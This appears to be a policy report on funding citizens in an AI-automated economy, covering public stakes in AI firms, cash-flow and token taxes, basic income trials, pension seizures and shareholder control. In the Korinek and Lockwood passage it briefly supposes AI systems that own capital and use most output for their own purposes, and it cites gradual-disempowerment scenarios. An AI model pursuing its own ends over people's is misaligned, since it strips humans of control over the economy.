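### Which shares a fund should hold

Norway exchanges its oil for a wide range of other assets because the country would otherwise depend too much on the oil price. In 2019 its government told the fund to sell its shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil. An AI fund that copied this policy would gradually sell its AI shares and buy many other kinds of assets.

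Holding fewer AI shares would protect citizens if AI companies turned out to be worth much less than investors think, but it would weaken the insurance that those shares give people whose jobs are at risk. Norway doesn't face this trade-off, because its other income rises when the oil industry does well. A fund should therefore keep more AI shares than Norway's example suggests if it is meant mainly to insure people against automation, and fewer if it is meant to provide a steady dividend.

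## Taxes and cash transfers compared with ownership

A government can receive part of a company's profits without owning shares. The US government, for example, collects 21% of companies' taxable profits through the corporate income tax. Under one kind of tax, the government would pay and receive the same amounts as a part-owner of every new project.

### A tax that works like a stake

Under a cash-flow tax, a company pays a percentage of the cash it gets from sales after subtracting what it spends on wages, supplies and new equipment. It can deduct the whole cost of equipment at once, whereas an ordinary profit tax makes it deduct that cost gradually, as the equipment wears out.

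If the tax rate is 25% and a profitable company spends 100 on a project, the deduction cuts this year's tax bill by 25, so the company puts in only 75 of its own money. Next year the project brings in 110, and the company pays 27.5 in tax and keeps 82.5. The company and the state each earn 10%, as they would if the state had bought a quarter of the project. Their returns would also be equal if the project earned more or lost money.

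| Project brings in | State gives up now | State gets next year | Company puts in | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 60 | 25 | 15 | 75 | 45 |
| 110 | 25 | 27.5 | 75 | 82.5 |
| 150 | 25 | 37.5 | 75 | 112.5 |

The wiki article *Cash-Flow Tax*, which calls the state a "silent partner", traces the result to the economist E. Cary Brown in 1948. The tax became a policy proposal in the 1978 Meade Report, named after James Meade, who also wanted a social dividend.

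When a company can immediately deduct the full cost of a 100 investment, a 25% tax reduces the state's revenue by 25 today. If the project brings in 110 next year, the state collects 27.5, which is worth 25 today if investors require a 10% return. The state therefore gains only from projects that return more than 10%, so the tax falls on economic rent, the profit above the return investors require. This is why Gale, Looney and Patel (2026), in *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law*, can propose a 25% rate and still expect companies to invest more.

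A stake bought on the stock market costs more because its price already includes expected profit. If everyone expects a project to bring in 150 next year, it is worth about 136 today, and a quarter of it costs 34 instead of 25. A state that pays 34 and gets 37.5 earns the ordinary 10% return, and the seller keeps the rent. A public fund that bought AI shares at market prices would therefore give citizens a share of any unexpected gains or losses, but none of the extra profit that investors already expect.

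### Where the match breaks down

Today's US tax is only partly a cash-flow tax. Since 2025, a permanent rule has let companies deduct the full cost of machinery at once, but they can also deduct interest, which a true cash-flow tax doesn't allow. The table shows what the state pays and receives at a 25% tax rate on the project that brings in 110. In the last row, the company borrows the 100 at 10% interest.

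| | State now | State next year |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow tax | −25 | +27.5 |
| Profit tax, with the cost deducted next year | 0 | +2.5 |
| Immediate deduction, plus interest deduction | −25 | +25 |

Under the profit tax, the state takes a quarter of the gain without putting in any money. The company's return falls from 10% to 7.5%, so it may drop the project. With both deductions, the state lends the company 25 interest-free. A company could then profit from borrowing to buy machines that earn just enough to cover the interest.

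Losses are also a problem for start-ups. A profitable company can deduct the cost of a failed project from its other income, but a start-up with no income has no tax bill to reduce. The state could send it a cheque for 25, though Gale and colleagues worry about fraud and about how large payments to corporations would look. They prefer to let companies carry the deduction forward with interest. That helps a start-up that eventually succeeds, but the state does not share the loss of one that closes.

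A higher rate on exceptional profits also breaks the match between the rate at which profits are taxed and the rate at which costs are deducted. Suppose an AI developer spends 100 on a model that has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in 1,100 and otherwise brings in nothing. At a flat 25%, the developer puts in 75 after the deduction and gets back 82.5 on average. If Congress taxes the 1,100 at 50% but the developer still deducts its costs at 25%, it still puts in 75 but gets back only 55 on average. *The right tax at the right time* favours a flat rate for this reason. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 suggests, among other things, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", as Angelo (2026) reports in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. Such a measure could easily tax successful models without sharing the cost of failed ones.

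Taking existing shares, as Senator Sanders proposes, is even less like a cash-flow tax, because the state would get half of each company without having paid half of its costs. The corporate tax would presumably continue. On $100 of taxable profit, the government would collect $21 in tax and the public would own half of the remaining $79, for a total of $60.50. Investors would also worry that Congress might do the same to new projects. If a project cost $100 and returned $110, and investors saw a one-in-five chance that Congress would take half of it, they would value that return at $99, less than the project's cost.

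Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, recalls a milder proposal by the economist Dean Baker to replace the corporate tax with a government stake of the same percentage. One attraction is that a shareholder owns the same fraction of the profit wherever the company books it. Gale and colleagues cite estimates that the United States was losing about $100 billion a year in tax revenue before 2017 because companies booked profits in low-tax countries.

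Gale and colleagues would tax sales to American customers, including imports, and exempt exports, so an AI developer that moved to Ireland would still owe tax on its sales to American subscribers. But the United States would collect nothing on what its AI companies sell abroad, whereas a public fund would own part of those profits. The tax is the better option for a country with many AI users and no large AI company, because it could tax its own customers' spending but would have to buy any shares.

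A tax also brings in cash, whereas a fund holding AI shares that pay no dividends would have to sell shares to raise it, as Avi-Yonah notes. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* replies that a fund with half the shares could sell some regularly and keep its influence, or borrow against the rest. A cash-flow tax would raise little at first from a company that is spending everything on data centres, because the company would have no positive cash flow to tax.

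Finally, a tax gives the government no shareholder votes. Avi-Yonah thinks control is the best reason for the state to hold shares, and suggests a "golden share", which lets a government block certain decisions without owning much of the company. The US government has one in US Steel. A government could combine a golden share with a cash-flow tax to get both money and some control without taking half the stock.

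### What a cash-flow tax would raise

Gale and colleagues estimate that the current tax on nonfinancial companies will raise $4.1 trillion over ten years. Switching to a cash-flow tax, ending most special tax breaks and raising the rate to 25% would increase this to $5.6 trillion. The extra $150 billion a year is about $440 per American, more than twice what a half stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would pay each person at a 5% payout.

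Taxing imports and exempting exports would bring the total to $8.7 trillion, though the government would give up perhaps $1.5 trillion in tariffs. These estimates assume that companies don't change their behaviour. They also cover the whole economy outside finance, which is the main reason the sums are larger than those from a fund limited to AI developers.

### Models of basic capital and basic income

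Suppose ten people own all the machines in a country of 100, and the machines earn 1,000 a year. Every citizen gets 3 a year whether the government divides 30% of the machines equally among all citizens or leaves the machines with their owners, taxes the earnings at 30% and shares out the money equally.

Growiec and colleagues reach this result in a more general model. Output requires physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. With partial automation, some essential tasks still need people, so people still earn wages and capital's share of income levels off below 100%. With full automation, capital's share approaches 100%, and the distribution of income depends almost entirely on who owns the capital or how heavily the government taxes it. In both cases, universal basic capital and a basic income funded by a capital tax can produce the same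 distribution of income.

If the machines' earnings double, the income from a citizen's shares rises from 3 to 6 without any new law, while a fixed basic income stays at 3 until the government raises it. Growiec and colleagues would tie the basic income to capital income, but they expect owners to lobby for slower increases and to hide profits from the tax.

The model's result depends on the assumption that hardware will be scarce and software won't. Once AI can do every task, developers can copy it onto any available chip, so software's share of income shrinks towards zero. If one developer could keep charging a high licence fee, as in the bookkeeping example, software would keep a large share and the model's conclusions would change. The model also leaves out how people decide to save, so we can't use it to judge whether a capital tax would slow investment more than handing out shares would.

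Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, do model those decisions. They assume that each tax has a single fixed rate, that everyone gets the same transfer and that people can borrow and save freely. If labour receives a share s of income, and a 1% rise in take-home pay makes people work ε% more, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is:

s ÷ (1 + εs)

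With ε at 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of output when labour gets 60% of income, and 18% when labour gets 20%. American governments now collect about a quarter of output in taxes, and a wage tax could no longer raise that much if labour's share fell below about 29%.

Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax doesn't penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. It also reaches existing wealth. If the tax adds 25% to prices, $100,000 of savings buys $80,000 of goods, so the tax works like a one-time levy of 20% on those savings plus a 20% tax on wages. A levy of half of people's wealth would correspond to a consumption tax of 100%.

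This conclusion depends on the owners of AI eventually spending their income on things the government can tax. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems own the capital and use most of the output for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would not reach that output, so they recommend taxing the capital itself. In their simplest case, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4% a year. Norway and Alaska withdraw close to that share of their funds each year for a similar reason, which is that taking more now leaves less capital to grow.

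They see public funds and universal basic capital as preparation for these changes rather than as substitutes for taxes, since shares would insure the public against a fall in revenue from wages. A tax on profits could provide some of the same insurance, but only if the government wrote it before knowing how AI would turn out.

### Robot taxes

The loss of wage taxes is one reason people propose taxing machines. For an American worker without children who earns $60,000, the government collects about $9,200 in payroll taxes, counting the employer's half, and about $5,000 in federal income tax. If the employer replaces the worker with a $10,000 agent and keeps the saving, its profit rises by about $54,600. The 21% corporate tax on that profit brings in $11,500, so the government loses about $2,700. If competition forces the employer to pass the saving on to customers, the government loses nearly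 all of the $14,200 in payroll and income taxes, apart from any tax on the AI supplier's profit.

Two well-known papers find a limited case for taxing robots. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, divides workers into those with routine jobs, which robots can do, and those with non-routine jobs, which robots make more productive. It finds that the government should tax robots while today's routine workers are still in the labour force, and stop once they have retired. This result depends on older workers being unable to change occupation while young people can choose non-routine jobs. If AI agents could do non-routine jobs too, young people would lose that option, and the argument for ending the tax when today's routine workers retire would fail.

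Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) makes a similar division but finds that the best policy could be either a tax or a subsidy. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, summarise this result as a subsidy while automation is new and a tax as machines get cheaper and inequality grows. For the United States, Thuemmel finds that a small tax would bring small gains, which fade as robots become very cheap. The key assumption is that the tax helps by narrowing wage gaps, which reduces the need to redistribute through income tax. The tax would therefore do little for people who no longer earn a wage.

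Syed and colleagues propose a more precise levy. Companies would register their agents and robots, and a public ledger would estimate how much of each firm's output came from people, AI, robots, data and other capital. The rate would rise if a firm replaced staff and fall if it retrained them. Part of the revenue would fund payroll tax cuts, and the rest would go into a public wealth fund that pays dividends and supports displaced workers.

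In the paper's example, a delivery firm keeps 30 of its 100 workers and adds AI dispatchers and delivery robots. The firm's value added is $1 million a month, and the ledger attributes 55% of it to the machines. After subtracting $50,000 of costs from the machines' share, the firm pays 12.6% of the remaining $500,000, or $63,000 a month, of which $37,800 goes into the fund. A year's deposits would total about $454,000, and a 5% payout on them would give each of the 70 displaced workers $324 a year. To replace a salary, the fund would have to grow for a long time or draw on many firms.

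The whole calculation depends on the 55%, which may have no correct value. If a parcel needs both a courier and a route-planning agent to reach the customer, removing either one loses the entire sale, so each seems to deserve all the credit. Economists have conventions for splitting the credit, but a firm and the tax office could use different ones and both be right. Syed and colleagues admit that firms would try to label replacement as assistance. They report that the plan stabilises public revenue and reduces poverty in a simulation, but they give no figures.

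### Taxing tokens and compute

A token tax avoids the need to decide who contributed what. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to what AI providers charge. At a rate of 10%, the government would get 10 cents on $1 of tokens. Data-centre operators would check the providers' figures, and the money would go to the country where customers use the tokens rather than the one that hosts the model.

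Others would charge a fixed amount per token. Wossnig mentions a proposal by the investor Mark Cuban and a "Token Tax" in the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow's worker-protection plan. Wossnig objects that a token count doesn't measure value and that providers can redefine the token. A charge of $1 per million tokens would raise a price of $8 to $9, but it would raise a price of 20 cents to $1.20, six times as much. It would therefore fall hardest on the cheap models that people with little money are likely to use.

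Wossnig prefers a tax on revenue, such as the tax of about 3% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3% would raise about $2 billion a year, or $6 per American, the same amount that a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay. The 10% tax proposed by Irwin and colleagues would raise about $20 per American from Anthropic. A business that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would receive no bill for using the model, so it would pay neither tax.

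Economists disagree about whether to tax businesses' use of AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) support such a tax because companies replace workers by using AI, and a tax on profits doesn't target that use. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only consumers' use of AI, since a tax on business use makes firms produce less efficiently and raises other prices.

A moderate token tax wouldn't save many jobs. The agent in the bookkeeping example does a $40 job for $3. A 10% tax would add at most 30 cents, and the tax would have to exceed 1,200% to make the human bookkeeper cheaper. The argument for a small token tax therefore depends on the revenue it raises. Growiec and colleagues expect the tax to reduce inequality at first, because ownership of AI software is even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general, but to lose its effect as software's share of income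 shrinks.

A tax on compute would last longer if hardware becomes the bottleneck. At the middle rental price used earlier, the AI chips in the United States would rent for about $2,200 per American each year, so a 10% tax on that rent would raise about $220 per person. Korinek and Lockwood object that the tax would discourage companies from building data centres, and they would mostly reserve it for the later stage in which AI systems own the capital. Companies could also build data centres abroad.

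*Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, would have governments cap the production of chips and robots and auction permits to build them. The revenue would fund a "Citizen's Dividend". The cap is meant to be international, so that companies couldn't avoid it by building elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues regard the permits as a capital tax that is harder to evade, because companies pay before they build.

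### Trials of cash payments

The largest American test of unconditional cash is a trial that Sam Altman supported. OpenResearch, a non-profit, randomly selected 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to get $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and another 2,000 to get $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and their household incomes averaged about $30,000, so the larger payment raised a typical household's income by about 40%.

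In 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that recipients of the larger payment were two percentage points less likely to work than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week, or roughly eight days a year. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. Since they received $11,400 a year more in payments, their other income was about 13 cents lower for each extra dollar. Their partners also worked a little less. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and didn't end up in better jobs.

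Recipients reported less stress and had more secure access to food in the first year, but these improvements faded. They spent at least $300 a month more, mostly on housing, food and cars. Their savings and debts both rose, and after three years they were no wealthier overall than the comparison group.

These measurements are better than those from Alaska's dividend, because the payment was much larger and recipients were chosen at random. But recipients knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. The fall in work would also matter less in an economy where agents did most of the work. The more important finding for the choice between cash and ownership is that $36,000 in cash didn't turn these people into owners of capital.

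European trials had different results. In Germany, just over 100 people living alone on low to middle incomes received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as much as the comparison group and saved a good part of the money. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and they reported better well-being and worked slightly more. People who can cover their basic needs may be more likely to save a payment than people who are behind on rent.

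### Cash or assets

Economists usually prefer giving people cash to giving them goods, because people know what they need. Trammell and Ho apply this reasoning to capital. Recipients of a basic income could buy bonds, non-voting shares, slightly more expensive voting shares or a family farm, or they could spend the money and trust that the next payment will come. Someone who put $100 a month into a fund that returned 7% a year would have about $42,000 after 18 years. A government that hands out shares that can't be sold makes this choice for everyone, including people who would be better off paying down credit card debt at 20%.

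The main difficulty with cash transfers is their cost. Paying $1,000 a month to 270 million American adults would take $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of the country's output. Even the full version of Gale and colleagues' tax would raise only about $870 billion a year, little more than a quarter of the amount needed. Many people would pay back part of their basic income in higher taxes, which would lower the net cost, but the government would still have to collect the money. Giving people enough shares to produce the same income would be no cheaper.

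Elon Musk suggests that the government could send people money without collecting it first. In June 2026, while politicians were discussing public stakes in AI companies, he wrote, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury". He gave no funding mechanism or timeline (The American Bazaar's *Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans*, 2026). He had already called for a "universal high income" and argued that the payments wouldn't cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods faster than the supply of money (Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*).

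That could be true if output grew fast enough. Americans hold roughly $23 trillion in cash and bank deposits, so printing $3.2 trillion would increase the money supply by about 14% in the first year. Prices would stay roughly stable if output also grew by 14%, several times its usual rate. If output grew by 3%, prices would rise by around a tenth, and people with bank savings would in effect have paid for much of the programme. Four months after that post, Musk promised SpaceX shares to every American child, so he evidently doesn't object to people owning shares as well.

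Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might still hand out capital instead of cash. One is that people may save too little or invest badly because they are used to always being able to earn a living and rely on the state. The OpenResearch trial gives this some support, although its participants may have had more urgent uses for the money. A less restrictive way to address this concern would be to pay part of the basic income into an investment account and let people opt out. Alternatively, the government could make a basic income as hard to sell as locked-up shares by forbidding people to borrow against future payments, as American law already does with social security.

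Concentrated ownership may also harm people who take no part in the sale. If a few owners controlled most of the machines, perhaps including armed drones, they could use them to dominate everyone else. Each citizen who sold a share would make this slightly more likely but bear only a tiny part of the risk, so too many might sell. This is the strongest of the three reasons for restricting sales, but it applies only to assets that give their owners real control. The index funds in Trump Accounts don't, because the fund's managers cast the votes.

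The remaining reason is economies of scale. Only large investors can buy into most private companies, but a public fund could do so on everyone's behalf and vote the shares as a block. This favours a public fund over millions of small accounts. It is a weaker reason to hand out shares in listed companies, since anyone with a basic income and a phone can already buy an index fund for a very small fee.

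## Whether property is harder to take away than a benefit

Some people would choose shares over a basic income that pays the same amount because they expect to keep the shares for longer. A government can stop sending cash, but shares belong to whoever holds them. The argument has four steps:

1. People whose labour nobody needs lose their bargaining power.
2. Benefits last only as long as the people who hold power support them.
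3. Property lasts without that support.
4. People should therefore acquire property while their labour still counts, instead of relying on benefits later.

Trammell and Ho describe a similar argument but think it may be too fatalistic. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) make the fullest case for the first two steps. Neither relies on property alone. Drago and Laine also want stronger democracies, and suggest a public fund or a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a plausible plan.

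### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that lives on income tax gains from good schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI does the work, the state will get its money from AI companies instead, and better schools will bring in nothing extra. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others.

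They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Kulveit and colleagues add that rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance could remove this limit on rulers' power and make protests much easier to stop.

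But oil states have treated their citizens very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout that period. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has shared the revenue without that threat.

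This evidence supports the first premise much more for autocracies than for established democracies. But even oil states need people to run ministries and guard palaces, so there is no example yet of a government that needs almost nobody. The premise also assumes that AI will keep improving until that point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several scenarios of gradual disempowerment. Recent progress makes the assumption easier to accept, but people who lose their jobs to AI can still vote, so the premise also requires elections to lose their force.

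### Benefits for people who don't work

Trammell and Ho counter the second premise by pointing out that nearly every developed country pays large sums to people whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable, especially the old and the disabled. The United States paid about $1.6 trillion in Social Security benefits to some 70 million people in 2025.

Pensioners are better placed than many other recipients to keep their benefits. They vote more than young people do, and many have working children who would otherwise have to support them. Most workers also expect to be old one day, but data centre owners don't expect to need benefits for people who lose their jobs to automation. Disabled people with little work history have less political influence, and their benefits have lasted, but at a low level. The American programme for them paid at most $967 a month in 2025, about three-quarters of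 the poverty line for one person. If AI took most jobs, people receiving benefits would be a majority of voters, which would help them as long as governments still depended on votes.

Trammell and Ho also explain why rich taxpayers might keep paying. Each pays because the others' taxes fund the courts that would pursue anyone who cheated. This could continue indefinitely, but a shock or a new deal among the wealthy could end it. Property depends on similar cooperation, since a shareholder also needs a court if the company refuses to pay a dividend.

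Drago and Laine expect competition between countries to reduce benefits, because a country that taxes AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind one that doesn't. Dividends would come under the same pressure, since a company that pays out $10 billion has $10 billion less to spend on data centres, whether it pays the money in tax or in dividends.

Kulveit and colleagues warn more specifically that a state that provides most people's income gains power over them. It could stop paying an opponent while continuing to pay everyone else. Ownership has a clearer advantage here, as an American case from the 1950s illustrates.

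### Flemming v. Nestor

Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913 and paid into Social Security from 1936 to 1955. He then began receiving a pension of $55.60 a month. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a law Congress had passed in 1954.

In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the government could stop Ephram Nestor's Social Security benefits. Paying into the programme had not given him "accrued property rights", because Congress had reserved the power to change it. The Constitution prevented only arbitrary cuts, and the majority didn't think this one was arbitrary. If Nestor had put the same money into shares, the government would normally have had to compensate him for taking them.

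The law can give benefits more protection than this. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the same court required a hearing before officials cut off someone's welfare payments. Since 1980, Germany's Constitutional Court has treated pension rights earned through contributions as property, though parliament can still adjust them. Social Security has weak legal protection, but Congress has treated it cautiously. When Congress raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67 in 1983, it spread the change over decades.

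### Governments that took pension accounts

Many governments have directly tested the third premise by setting up compulsory pension accounts that hold investments in people's own names. According to *Reversing pension privatization*, by Ortiz, Durán Valverde and colleagues, thirty countries fully or partly privatised their compulsory pensions from 1981 to 2014, and eighteen had at least partly reversed this by 2018. Some only reduced contributions or let people leave. Argentina, Hungary and Poland moved the savings themselves to the state, while Chile let people withdraw theirs.

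| | What happened | Amount | What people got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2008 | The state took all the accounts | $25.5 billion | Rights to a public pension |
| Hungary, 2010–11 | The state pressed people to give up their accounts | $11 billion | Rights to a public pension |
| Poland, 2014 | The state took 51.5% of the funds' assets | 153 billion zlotys, about $49 billion | Rights to a public pension |
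| Chile, 2020–21 | People withdrew their savings early | About $50 billion | Cash |

Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, announced the takeover of private pension accounts in October 2008, saying it would protect savers from the financial crisis. The accounts belonged to 9.5 million people, about a quarter of the population, according to PBS's *Argentina Responds to Global Financial Crisis* (2008). *Pension Privatization and Reversal of Pension Reforms in Argentina* (Bertranou, Cetrángolo and colleagues, 2018) puts the transfer at $25.5 billion, or about $2,700 per account.

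The accounts had never been very safe from the government, because 60% of the money was in its own bonds, according to a US embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*. In 2001 the government forced the funds to accept later repayment, and it then converted their bonds into pesos, as Project Syndicate describes. When it took the accounts in 2008, it cancelled much of what it still owed them.

Hungary pressed people to give up their private pension accounts without formally confiscating them. According to *Reversing Privatization and Re-Nationalizing Pensions in Hungary* (Szikra, 2018), the government announced that anyone who kept a private account would earn no further state pension, which was meant to provide 75% of their retirement income. Their employers would still have to pay into the state scheme. To avoid a challenge in the Constitutional Court, the government renamed the employers'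 contributions "social taxes", which gave nobody a claim to benefits.

About three million people had accounts. They had a month to decide whether to keep them, and 97% gave them up. The largest protest that Szikra mentions drew about 3,000 people. Some members took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which declined to hear it because the members had made their own choice.

Poland took only part of its pension funds' assets, 51.5% according to Jakubowski (2015) in *New Legal Standards for Investment Policy of Open Pension Funds*. On 3 February 2014 the funds handed over assets worth 153 billion zlotys, including treasury bonds with a face value of about 130 billion. The government cancelled the bonds, which reduced its debt by 7.6% of GDP, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Information on the transfer of part of open pension funds' assets*.

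Poland's Constitutional Tribunal later found the change largely legal (IPE, *Polish pension reform 'largely legal', Constitutional Tribunal rules*). One likely reason is that the constitution treats pension contributions as a public burden, much like a tax (Wantoch-Rekowski, 2020, *Pensions and pension insurance contributions in the light of Polish constitutional regulations*). The OECD warned that the transfer undermined trust in the pension system (IPE, *Polish pensions raid 'harmed credibility' of future reforms*).

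Savers in all three countries got a promise of a public pension in return, which may have been a good exchange for some. Szikra cites an estimate that Hungarians who paid into the mixed private and public system for 20 years would have received pensions 9.8% to 12.5% lower than those who stayed in the public one. But the Hungarian government has since spent the reserves on other things, so these savers now depend on future taxpayers.

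The accounts were unusually easy to take because the state had made people save, a small number of funds held the money, and much of it was in government bonds that the state could cancel. None of these governments took ordinary share portfolios in the same way. Accounts such as America's Trump Accounts would be somewhere in between, because a government programme runs them but they hold company shares, which a government that seized them would have to sell before it could spend the money.

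### Chile's withdrawals

Chile's pension accounts held over $200 billion when the pandemic began, more than 80% of the country's GDP. Congress then let people withdraw part of their savings three times, though those with small balances could take everything. The withdrawals removed around $50 billion and left 4.2 million people with no retirement savings, according to *Early Pension Withdrawals in Chile During the Pandemic*, by Fuentes, Mitchell and Villatoro.

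Chilean legislators let people withdraw their own savings during an emergency because people demanded it, and the state took none of the money. Poorer households withdrew a larger part of their savings, which may have been sensible if they had lost their income. But a ban on selling shares for 18 or 20 years would face the same pressure if AI caused mass layoffs, and it would last only as long as voters accepted it.

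People in Chile lost retirement income by withdrawing and spending savings that were their own property. A state benefit, the more generous pension introduced in 2022, will make up for much of that income.

### When the legislature does nothing

Property and benefits both need political support, but they differ in how often a legislature must act to keep them in place. Alaska's legislature has to approve the dividend every year, so opponents can cut it by refusing to agree to a larger one. Shares stay with their owner unless the legislature passes a law to take them, which is a real advantage in a country where passing laws is hard.

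Some benefits have much of the same advantage. Social Security payments continue and rise with prices unless Congress changes the law, at least until the programme's reserves run out, which official forecasts expect in the early 2030s. But a payment fixed at $1,000 would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years if prices rose by 3% a year, without any vote. Fixed amounts can go unadjusted for decades. In 2025 the American programme for disabled people with little work history still excluded most single people with more than $2,000 in savings, a limit unchanged since 1989.

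A basic income that rises automatically and has its own source of revenue could therefore last longer than shares in a state-run account. Having both would protect people against a government that took away only one of them. It would help less against a government that no longer needed its citizens, because that government could take the shares and stop the payments at the same time.

### Whether small shareholders can direct a company

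People could also keep their income but lose any say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". Dividends might rise while companies devoted more land, energy and computing to purposes few people chose or understood. Shares protect against this only if shareholders can use them to direct companies.

Small shareholders rarely vote. Someone with $500 of shares gains $5 from a decision that makes the company worth 1% more, which hardly justifies the time it takes to read the proposal. In the United States, individual investors vote only about 30% of their shares, compared with about 80% for institutions. Suppose citizens own 60% of a company, its founder owns 20% and institutions own the rest. If citizens vote 30% of their shares, their votes represent only 18% of the company, so the founder can outvote them even if they all agree.

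Non-voting shares wouldn't give citizens even those 18 votes, and shares with extra votes can leave other shareholders with almost as little power. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta's shares but controlled about 61% of the votes, so he could outvote all the other shareholders combined. Index fund managers vote on behalf of their investors, and the three largest managers already cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. Giving every citizen an index fund would probably increase that fraction.

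Hungary's pension funds are an extreme example of how little control legal ownership can give. The members owned the funds and elected representatives to their assemblies, but banks and insurance companies had founded the largest funds and filled most of the board seats with their own staff. Without seeking other bids, these boards hired the founding companies to run the funds. Running costs should have been 4% to 5% of contributions but came to more than 10%. According to Szikra, the minutes of the assemblies record no opposition.

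A public fund avoids the problem of scattered votes, but its managers answer to the government. If a government stopped caring about its citizens, as the first two premises imply it would, it would still control the fund meant to protect them. Personal accounts leave citizens less dependent on the government but give them less influence over companies. A compromise would be to let people assign their votes to an association of their choice, such as a union or consumer group, and withdraw them at any time. Each association could then vote a large block of shares without the government's involvement.

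Drago and Laine prefer a more personal kind of control. In the long run, they want an economy of AI agents, each tied to one person and dependent on that person's judgement and taste. The agent's work would earn its owner an income, which the state would tax like wages. This would give owners "owned rather than borrowed power".

An agent's owner would have more say over its work than a shareholder has over a company, but this may not give the owner any bargaining power. A strike works because employers lose money until the strikers return. If the bookkeeper in the earlier example withdrew an agent that does the accounts for $3, the shopkeeper could hire a copy of the same agent within minutes. Drago and Laine's plan therefore depends on owners knowing something that other people's agents can't easily learn.

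### A switch for every owner

The "kill switches" that Trammell and Ho imagine would give owners the most direct control. Citizens without jobs could strike by shutting down or even destroying machines they own. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects gun owners' neighbours from oppression as well as the owners.

In a hypothetical country, each of 10 million citizens owns a machine that produces $50,000 of goods a year. The government announces that it will keep all the earnings, and a fifth of the owners switch off their machines in protest. The country loses output at a rate of $100 billion a year, while each striker gives up about $137 a day that the government was going to take anyway. The threat of a strike works as long as replacing 2 million machines is slow or expensive, but if robots can build the replacements in a month,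 the government can wait it out.

The switches would be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm. Suppose making a medicine takes 100 machines in sequence, each with a different owner, and each machine is switched off on 1% of days, independently of the others. All 100 would be running on about 37% of days (0.99¹⁰⁰). A few angry owners could also cut off a hospital's electricity or a city's water, and criminals or a foreign army might find one flaw that worked on every switch. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that putting such devices in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if done badly.

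Some of these risks have partial remedies. The devices could pause machines but not destroy them, hospitals and water supplies could be exempt, and a shutdown could require a tenth of the owners in a district to agree. But the last rule would bring back the difficulty of organising a strike and give the police a group to infiltrate. Citizens would also have to trust whoever made and installed the devices. Trammell and Ho suggest that the state might do this more cheaply than millions of separate owners, but the state is also the institution most likely to want a way to disable the devices.
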